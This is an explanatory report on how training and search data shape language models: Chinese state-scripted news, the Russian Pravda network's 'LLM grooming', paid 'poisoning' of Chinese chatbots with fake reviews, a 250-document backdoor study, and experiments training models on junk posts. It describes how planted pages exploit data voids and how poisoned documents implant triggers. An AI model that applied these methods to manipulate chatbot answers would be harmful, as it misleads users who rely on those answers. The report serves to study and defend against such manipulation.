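China is only one country, and Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides press control. The last study therefore covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This threshold makes it likely that most text in the language comes from a single media system. It excludes Spanish and Arabic, for example, but includes Vietnamese, Turkish, Polish and Icelandic.

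For each country, the group asked the four commercial models about 134 questions in the national language and in English, and compared the favourability of the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with little press freedom, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models' answers differed little between the two languages, and the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

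The pattern mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so models are not simply more polite about everything in Turkmen. The pattern held with five other measures of press freedom and when the group replaced English with Spanish. When the group replaced English with Chinese, it held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet.

The questions are a slightly imperfect measure of support for a government. For most countries, half of the politicians in the questions belong to the opposition, and praise for an opposition leader hardly shows support for the government. But these politicians appear in only about an eighth of the questions, and the pattern was similar across question types.

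The study also cannot separate the effect of scripted praise from the effect of missing criticism. Norwegian newspapers compete partly by exposing the government's failures, so Norwegian training data contains a good deal of bad news about Norway. In Turkmenistan, nobody can publish that kind of article. A model would therefore be more favourable towards the government in Turkmen even if the government had scripted no news at all.

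### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. By the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models in it, so the group repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

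This rerun also fixes a weakness in the original method. The first tests sent refusals to the judge, and an answer usually beats a refusal, so a model that refused more often in English would have looked more favourable in Chinese. The rerun excluded every question a model had refused in either language, and the gap remained. It also used a panel of six judges, so the sizes of the old and new gaps are not directly comparable.

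The most slanted model in such a test can show the smallest gap between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, scored only 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no difference, because it praised China's political system in English as well. The original paper had already compared an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, directly with GPT-4o and found R1 more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Measuring the gap helps detect an influence specific to Chinese text, but it can miss a slant that a model has in every language.

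*Cross-National Audit* repeats the 37-country comparison on newer models and finds the same relationship with press freedom. Refusals are a bigger problem here. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's results leave out a third of the questions, perhaps the most sensitive ones.

### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their six studies could have other explanations, some of them more innocent, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

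Chinese text may be favourable to China for reasons other than state scripting. People everywhere tend to write about their own country as insiders, and many Chinese people sincerely approve of their government. The training experiment partly supports this explanation, because ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable. The group replies that scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news from the same press about similar subjects.

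That is good evidence that scripted articles have an especially strong effect, but the scripting itself may not be the cause. The matching used broad topics such as "local politics" or "business and finance". Within local politics, the scripted articles may have been about Party leaders and the unscripted ones about bus routes, and text about leaders would have a larger effect on questions about leaders. The group acknowledges that the matching leaves some differences in subject.

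The state also influences the ordinary web text. People in China publish under censorship, so the pages that remain are more favourable to Beijing than what people would write if they were free to. It would help to train the model on a fourth set of documents, by Chinese speakers in places with a free press, such as Taiwan. If these also made the model more favourable to Beijing, the language or culture would be part of the cause. If they did not, the cause would more likely be censorship or other conditions on the mainland.

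The gap between languages could also come from post-training. Companies do most of this work in English, and the people who rank English answers may prefer a critical tone about authoritarian governments. Post-training would then have moved the English answers further from the pretraining text than the Chinese answers. The experiment with Chinese instructions shows that the language of post-training matters.

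The comparison of countries is the best evidence against this explanation. If post-training alone produced the pattern, its effects would have to follow press freedom across 37 languages. Companies probably wouldn't arrange that on purpose. It could happen by accident if they neglected the languages of countries with little press freedom, but they presumably do little post-training in Icelandic or Estonian either, and Iceland and Estonia have high press freedom. Post-training probably affects the size of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

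A small additional study of vaccines also supports training text as the explanation. The group looked at 41 vaccine schedules in over 59 countries and found signs that answers depend on what health authorities have published in each language, which an English-speaking rater's political tastes could not easily explain.

The third doubt is how closely the Llama experiment resembles real pretraining, which Waight and colleagues concede they don't know. As usual in continued pretraining, the new text came all together at the end, and models tend to retain recent text better than older text. State-coordinated text also makes up a far smaller share of a real corpus. If Chinese makes up about 5% of a crawl and 1.64% of the Chinese pages match state-coordinated media, only about one page in 1,200 contains such text.

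The share of copied text is much higher than this average for some subjects. Nearly a quarter of the Chinese pages about plenums contain copied official text, so a model has few other sources from which to learn how people discuss them in Chinese. This may be why a small share of a corpus can affect answers on a narrow subject. It also fits the group's hypothesis that an institution influences models most when it publishes a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

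There is strong evidence that commercial models were trained on state-coordinated text and that such text can shift a model's stance. It plausibly explains most of the gap in commercial models, but this is unproven. A more direct test would be to pretrain two small models from scratch on the Chinese part of CulturaX, one with the 3.1 million matching pages and one with those pages replaced by other Chinese pages on the same subjects. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch too expensive, but a well-funded group could afford two small ones. A third model, trained with only the copies on commercial sites removed, would show how much reposting adds to what the official sites supply.

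The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments published this text to influence language models, though there is such evidence for the operators of some sites discussed in the next section. The scripts date from as early as 2012, when they were written for people to read. A content farm would not have needed a political motive to copy them, since a page of official news can carry advertisements like any other.

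## The Pravda network and websites written for AI systems to read

The Pravda network is a group of near-identical websites that copy text from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate it automatically and publish thousands of articles a day. Hardly anyone visits them. Several research groups have concluded that the operators want language models to pick up the text, but nobody has shown the same motive behind the Chinese news scripts.

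### One page design in 47 languages

*Portal Kombat* (VIGINUM, 2024) was the first detailed description of the network. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced 193 sites to the same infrastructure. The oldest group consists of 147 sites, dating from 2013 onwards, that mostly publish local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites appeared in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, with addresses such as kherson-news.ru. The last five, from 2023, have "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names and publish in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

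The five pravda sites share a layout, a server and an icon, and publish no original articles. In under three months of 2023 they published 152,464 items copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. The automatic translation is poor. One French article about Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, rendered her surname as "the Column".

The newest count comes from CheckFirst, a Finland-based group that monitors the network. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026. About 18,000 more appear every day. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the company in occupied Crimea that VIGINUM had linked to the network, but the pace of publication has hardly changed since.

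In early February 2026, more than twenty of the sites reported that Ukraine's president had discussed the "catastrophic" state of the front in a call with Belgium's prime minister. They offered no evidence, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A reader who searched for the story would have found it on many apparently separate sites in several languages.

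Few people read the Pravda network's websites. One of the English sites has 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state outlet RT, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

### The case for a machine audience

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued that the network publishes so much text for so few readers that the text is probably meant for the training data of language models. It introduced the term "LLM grooming" for this suspected practice. The project extrapolated its estimate of 3.6 million articles a year from average output over 48 hours, though others often repeat it as a count for 2024. By CheckFirst's newer figures, the network published only about 3 million articles from June 2023 to the end of 2024, so the estimate was either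 somewhat high or included sites that CheckFirst leaves out.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "by pushing these Russian narratives" Russia could "change worldwide AI", according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard describes Dougan as a source of claims that the Pravda network republishes, but does not show that he runs it.

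High volume and low readership are weak evidence by themselves that the network writes for AI systems, because most content farms publish far more than anyone reads. The network's older sites predate chatbots by nearly a decade, and VIGINUM found that the network's pages were optimised for search engines. One French page came first on Google for the unusual query "leader palestine syndicate". DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) gives another plausible motive, getting around sanctions on Russian media.

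The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The documents describe websites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including imitations of Wikipedia for Armenia and about 200,000 pages for Germany. The agency built at least three of the imitations before the hosting company blocked them. The operators of the Pravda network may well have similar plans, but no comparable documents from them have become public.

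### Live search and training

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer through training data or through live search. In live search, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, and a program adds text from the results to the prompt. The model can then repeat claims from a page that was not in its training data. If the chatbot's company blocks the site, the page stops influencing answers through search from the next query onward.

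If a model learned a page in training, the page still affects its answers when search is off. Only training could give the model itself a new stance. A chatbot that repeats a false story from a search result may be bad at judging sources, but its values haven't necessarily changed.

A link to a Pravda page in a model's answer is evidence of live search. A false claim without a link is harder to trace, since it could come from training, from another site with the same story, or from a guess. To detect whether a model was trained on the network's pages, researchers have to switch off search and test whether the model can state a claim that only the network published, or continue one of its articles word for word.

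### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in the rest. They linked to the network's articles in 56 answers (12%).

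The 33% figure is a poor measure of ordinary use because it pools the three kinds of prompt. A chatbot that answered every honest question correctly but complied with every malicious request would have scored 33%. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with only a note of caution.

The links show that chatbots were using live search. One cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. No model then on the market could have learned that article in training.

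In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report far fewer repetitions of false claims. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions in English, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and four used a Pravda link to support a claim.

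The difference in prompts probably explains much of the gap, because Alyukov and colleagues used no malicious requests. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for almost seven weeks, so the companies had had time to react and search engines could find articles debunking the claims.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The links came from questions about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. A search for that claim finds little except the sites that invented it. None of the links came from the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

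Their title says that the links reflect "information gaps, not manipulation", but the data don't fully support that claim. A gap explains why a chatbot finds a page, but not why somebody published it. They argue that an operator who wanted to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda copies everything. But copying 18,000 articles a day fills many gaps even if the operator doesn't target them.

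Their design also makes it hard to draw conclusions about training. About two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, which never linked to a Pravda site. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or accepted the question's premise.

### Later tests, and answers in Russian

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) rates the risk of disinformation on news sites. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models only on data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

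These rates are much higher than the 5% in the earlier test, as expected if gaps make chatbots vulnerable. Blocking the sites may not be enough to protect chatbots. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, nearly all of them disappeared from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the same claims are easy to find on other sites.

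The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them.

The largest test compared languages. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. They counted how often the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced:

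| Language of the answer | Answers citing such sources |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

A simple shortage of text cannot explain this order, because far more text exists in Russian than in Latvian. Russian state media presumably make up much of the results of a Russian-language search. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, the rate for Russian answers was 20.9%.

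The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations in Latvia. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Hostile citations were most frequent on well-documented subjects, so data voids don't explain them either. The assistants' answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase before the election, and attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

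### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

All these audits examined what chatbots say when they can search the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) instead looked for the network's English-language domain in Common Crawl. The archive had 37 articles from that domain in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's program had begun to give the domain a higher rating. That rating depends on links from other sites, and CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia in March 2025. The Pravda site also publishes a list of its pages for crawlers to follow. By contrast, many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese operation, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive contains only empty pages from those sites.

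Even if all 40,000 pages came from one monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, they would still be only one page in 50,000. FineWeb2 can contain hardly any of them, because its crawls end in 2024. They are more likely to appear in corpora built from newer crawls. Pages like these are also more likely to matter in languages with less text, but DFRLab counted only the English domain.

It is not known whether any model has learned from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, with the same kind of completion test that Waight and colleagues used for scripted news. The model's training text ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab used older propaganda. The model continued an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

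The model could not continue articles from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page can be in the crawl without being used to train the model. That is true, but the test doesn't prove it happened here. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly passages that occur many times, so Meta may have trained on these pages even though the model can't continue them.

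Some developers already filter such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data and filtered Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter matters because, as NewsGuard points out, the network's articles remain available from the state media and Telegram channels that it copies.

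### Paid placement in Chinese chatbots

Chinese companies sell a commercial version of the same service as "generative engine optimization" (GEO). The term covers any attempt to make chatbots find and cite a client's pages, including honest attempts. Chinese media call the dishonest kind "poisoning".

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how fake reviews can influence chatbots' recommendations on its consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. At its request, an industry insider made up a smartwatch called the Apollo-9 and used software from an ordinary shopping site to write and post reviews by fictional customers and experts. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot recommended the watch within hours, and that several chatbots did so three days later. Caixin Global's *How gamed AI answers can lead investors astray* (2026) reports that the insider needed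 only a little over ten fake articles.

The watch was easy to promote because nobody else had written about it. The insider created a data void by inventing the name, then filled it. The same could happen with an invented laboratory in Armenia. An established product would be harder to promote this way because a search would also find genuine reviews.

The World Internet Conference (2026), a China-based organisation, explains that the method works through live search. Three days is far too short to train and release a new model, but the articles could enter a later crawl, and a quality filter would probably accept a fluent product review. Jiemian's *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers* connects the problem to the older business of content farms, whose ranking articles already make Chinese search results easy to manipulate.

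Officials have mostly responded with warnings. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that regulators and experts spoke out after the broadcast. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, treats the programme as a sign of closer regulation.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

DFRLab supports its warning about training data with a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with Britain's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute. The study found that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed was nearly constant across model sizes. Common Crawl has 160 times as many English Pravda pages as the 250 documents in that finding.

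But the study planted a narrow behaviour. To see why that is cheap, imagine 250 documents in which a meaningless code word is always followed by nonsense. No other document uses the word, so everything the model learns about it comes from the attacker, however large the corpus is. On a real subject, the planted documents compete with everything else on it. If n other documents cover the subject, the planted share is

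250 / (250 + n)

These invented cases show how quickly it falls:

| Subject | Other documents | Planted share |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningless code word | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure village | 50 | 83% |
| A minor politician | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| A major war | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

If the corpus doubles in size, the attacker needs about twice as many documents to influence what the model says about the war, but no more than before to plant a response to the code word. This calculation is rough, because models also generalise from one subject to another, and repeated wording may have more influence than its share suggests. Still, a value affects a far wider range of responses than a single code word does.

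DFRLab also says that only complete retraining can remove harmful content from a model. This claim is probably too strong for political slant, since post-training in Chinese weakened the effect of Chinese state news on Llama models. Through training, the Pravda network is most likely to influence a model on obscure subjects with few other sources. On those subjects, the model is more likely to learn a false fact than a general sympathy for Russia.

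## Experiments that train models on junk text

Audits of finished chatbots struggle to separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the training text themselves. The experiment with scripted Chinese news did this, but its documents had a political slant that most content farm pages lack. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested plain junk by training four language models on English posts from Twitter/X. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the supposed mental effect of too much trivial online content, and the researchers wanted to know whether it has a similar effect on language models.

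### Two kinds of junk posts

Under the group's first definition, a junk post has at most 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions, such as likes and reposts. The control posts have over 100 tokens and no reactions.

The second definition depends on content. A GPT model labelled posts as junk if they contained, for example, conspiracy theories, clickbait, repetitive promotion or boasts about holidays. The control posts were accurate, reasoned or educational.

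Each set had about 1.22 million tokens. The group trained each model for three passes on one set or a mixture of junk and control posts. They then trained it on 5,000 instructions with answers, because training on posts had weakened its ability to follow instructions. They trained a baseline version on the instructions but not on any posts.

Four of the tests matter most here. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, which the models answered after being prompted to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated how far each answer complied on a scale up to 100. TRAIT is a multiple-choice personality questionnaire.

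These are the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B under the first definition:

| Posts in the extra training | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 33.5 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 21.9 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 | 21.8 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
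| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 47.0 |

Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of junk rose, which is good evidence that something about the junk posts caused the decline. The psychopathy score is harder to interpret. It rose from 2.2 at baseline to 75.7 after training on junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody had liked. About half of the rise therefore came from something other than junk, perhaps from training on tweets of any kind or from any further training of a finished assistant. Only the remaining 36 points can be attributed to junk.

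Even that difference is uncertain. Another table in the same paper, apparently for the same model and mixtures, lists a psychopathy score of 57.2 instead of 29.4 at 50% junk, and an AdvBench risk of 77.6 instead of 68.0 after training on control posts. If the two tables show separate runs of one experiment, chance can move the scores by 10 to 30 points.

### Personality scores in the other three models

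Fortune (2025) reported that junk training made the models less agreeable and brought out psychopathy and narcissism, and named Llama and Alibaba's Qwen together. The scores for each model show a much less uniform effect:

| Model | Psychopathy: baseline | Control | Junk | ARC-Challenge: baseline | Control | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
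| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 |

Compared with control posts, junk lowered the reasoning score in all four models and raised the AdvBench risk by 1 to 21 points. But the large jump in psychopathy occurred only in Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is almost the same size, hardly changed, and Qwen 3 scored far lower after junk training than before. Agreeableness fell by 11 points in Llama and by 2 or 3 in the Qwen models. Narcissism rose in three of the four models.

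A questionnaire is also weak evidence about a model's behaviour, for the reasons given in the first section. A model trained on thousands of angry one-liners may choose the callous option more often without acting more callously in a real task. AdvBench measures behaviour more directly, but it covers only compliance with harmful requests.

### Ordinary web text as a comparison

The control posts are themselves an unusual selection, so the October 2026 version of the study also reports two broader comparisons for Llama 3 8B, using random posts and C4, a cleaned English corpus from Common Crawl.

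| Extra training text | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Junk posts still did the most damage, but cleaned web pages caused about half of the total drop in reasoning and half of the rise in AdvBench risk. The effect of junk on reasoning shrinks from 14.9 points to 9.4 when measured against web pages. Xing and colleagues point out that earlier research found that harmless further training can weaken an assistant's refusals. The comparison does not include personality scores, so ordinary web pages might also raise Llama's psychopathy score.

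The learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves a model's internal numbers, matters at least as much as the choice of posts. At ten times the usual rate, control posts lowered Llama's RULER score to 40.3, far below the 71.0 that junk produced at the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, even the junk-trained model scored 87.6. Neither setting resembles pretraining, which the group says it did not try to simulate.

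The damage was hard to undo. The group tried training the model on 50,000 instructions, ten times as many as before, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge, and its AdvBench risk remained 17.4 points higher. Part of this gap presumably comes from continued training in general, since the versions trained on control posts or web pages also did worse than the baseline.

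A test with the larger Llama 3 70B covered only the science questions. Its ARC-Challenge score without step-by-step reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on junk posts, about the same drop as in the 8B model. That test had no control posts, so it can't separate the effect of junk from the effect of further training.

### Viral posts and content farm pages

Much of the decline in reasoning came from the brevity of the posts. In three-quarters of its wrong answers on ARC-Challenge, the junk-trained Llama answered without any reasoning, which a model could easily learn from posts of at most 30 tokens. The posts' popularity also mattered. A version trained on short posts regardless of popularity scored 65.7%, compared with 57.3% for the junk-trained model.

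Post length affected safety more than popularity did. AdvBench risk was 89.8 after training on short posts and 61.2 after training on long ones, compared with 71.2 for popular posts and 64.8 for unpopular ones. Content farm articles are usually long, so the effect of length may not apply to them.

The posts also differ from content farm pages in tone and repetition. The short, popular posts contained more anger and negative feeling than their controls, which might explain some of the personality scores. Content farm pages, such as guides to washing-machine repair, rarely contain anger. Exact duplicates made up 5.1% of the short, popular posts, compared with 14.1% of the controls, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of the same page appearing 300 times.

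The second definition comes closer to content farms because it includes clickbait and promotional spam, but junk chosen this way had weaker effects. In Llama, training on these posts instead of control posts lowered the ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7 but left the AdvBench risk score almost unchanged (84.4 against 83.8). Agreeableness rose. The psychopathy score was 46.1 after pure junk and 25.8 after control posts, but only 9.3 after a mixture with 80% junk, a pattern too irregular to support a claim about values.

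### Invented biographies and the space for facts

Template pages could also harm a model by using up capacity needed for other things. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in sentences drawn from a set of templates. Because the facts are random, a model can reproduce them only if it has stored them.

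The number of possible values determines how much information a fact contains. A birth date with 67,200 possibilities contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and a whole biography contains 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The researchers estimated how many bits a model had stored and divided by its number of parameters:

capacity ratio = bits stored / parameters

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 210,000 people.

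Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The table compares each result with the result for 100 exposures and no junk.

| Junk | Exposures to each useful fact | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from a pool of 100 million other people | 100 | up to 20-fold |
| Same | 300 | 3-fold |
| Same | 600 | 1.5-fold |
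| Same | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Same, with a marker before each useful biography | 100 | 2-fold |
| Same, with a marker before each useful biography | 300 | none |
| Biographies of 1,000 other people, over and over | 100 | none |

With a 20-fold loss, the model in the example would have room for only about 10,500 people. A likely reason for the loss is that the junk biographies rarely described the same person twice. Each person in the large pool appeared at most 0.2 times on average, so what the model learned about one of them was unlikely to help again, but every biography still pulled its parameters towards a new set of facts. The small pool contains only about 47,600 bits, so the model could learn it early, and the repeated biographies then required little further adjustment.

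The harmful junk in this experiment was text that put many unique facts into standard sentences, and heavy repetition did no damage. The shared advice on 301 versions of the Luoyang repair page resembles the harmless repeated text, while the phone numbers, like the serial numbers on millions of product pages, resemble the harmful unique facts. The result also suggests that a gambling slogan repeated a million times may waste less of a model's capacity than its frequency implies, although it still uses computing time.

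### Exact copies

Repetition can nevertheless harm a model. For *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated English web text. Repeated documents supplied 10% of the tokens in each run, and the researchers varied how many different documents made up that 10%. For the largest model, which trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, the repeated part could be 69 million tokens seen ten times or 690,000 tokens seen 1,000 times.

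Prediction error on new text was highest in the middle of the range. For the largest model, it peaked when the model saw a set of about 4.5 million tokens roughly 155 times. With few repeats, the text is still varied enough to be useful, and a very small set probably takes little capacity to memorise. In between, the set is large enough to take up a good deal of capacity and repetitive enough to encourage memorisation.

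At their worst, the repeats raised prediction error by only 1.0–4.2%. That sounds harmless, but lowering the error by a few per cent takes a lot of extra computation. The group therefore calculated the waste as

waste = 1 − C*/C

where C is the computation a run used and C* is what a run without repeats would have needed to reach the same error. For the largest model, the worst case wasted about a third of the computation.

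These results fit those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose 1,000 constantly recurring people are like the very small set. However, the studies used different measures, and a model can get slightly worse at predicting text without storing fewer of the facts it is tested on.

Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that the most harmful number of repeats falls as models get larger. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 repeats. Extending this trend to today's much larger models would put the worst point at a handful of repeats, but they warn against using their formula for exact predictions at that scale. A template site with 300 surviving copies of each page could fall within or far beyond the harmful range, depending on the model.

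### Web addresses as source labels

In the biography experiment, a marker on the useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold, although nobody had told the model what the marker meant. The model could learn that facts after the marker recur and are worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest using web addresses as markers, for example by putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia.

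Later tests on real text support part of this idea. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more from the same amount of data when each document began with its web address. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched, on average across nine tests, a model trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Labels for educational quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training, which is a little surprising because a direct label for quality might seem more useful than a website's name.

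Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden rules behind each text. Models trained with labels did worse on some tasks because they were less able to infer from a short passage what kind of text it was. Users' questions are often short and unlabeled, so this weakness could matter in practice.

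For content farms, a label would probably work best when one domain holds many similar pages. It would help less with text copied across thousands of domains, like the Chinese state news. These tests measured knowledge and skill rather than attitudes. A model that stores fewer facts from a labelled source may still absorb its attitudes, or may learn to express them only when the label is present. The second possibility is plausible because the first of the later studies found that a suitable address in the prompt can steer a model's output.

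### Toxic posts and later detoxification

Removing junk from pretraining data may not be the best remedy, even if the junk changes a model's tendencies. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on a mix of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

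Before any treatment, the models with more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. The group then tried several ways to detoxify them. One was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers find parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text, then push that activity towards the harmless side. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text and two common kinds of post-training. An automatic rating tool scored the results from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. These are the scores on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that includes hostile text about minorities:

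| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with 4chan text was more toxic before treatment but less toxic under every treatment. Li and colleagues explain that when a model has little toxic training text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts. With more examples, the representation becomes more distinct, so a treatment can suppress toxicity more precisely. In support of this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the internal activity of the model with 25% 4chan text.

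Strong steering also raised prediction error on ordinary text, from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. At medium strength, the 4chan model's error was 2.85, so it can be compared more fairly with the strongly steered clean model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With steering, adding more 4chan text reduced toxicity only until it made up about 10% of the training data, but models trained on larger shares were still less toxic than the clean one.

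This finding probably doesn't apply well to content farms. Developers know they want to remove toxicity, and they have tools to measure it. They have no comparable measure for the outlook of a translated advice article, so post-training is unlikely to target it. Any tendency a model learned from such articles would then remain, as toxicity did in the 4chan models before detoxification.

### The repair page as training text

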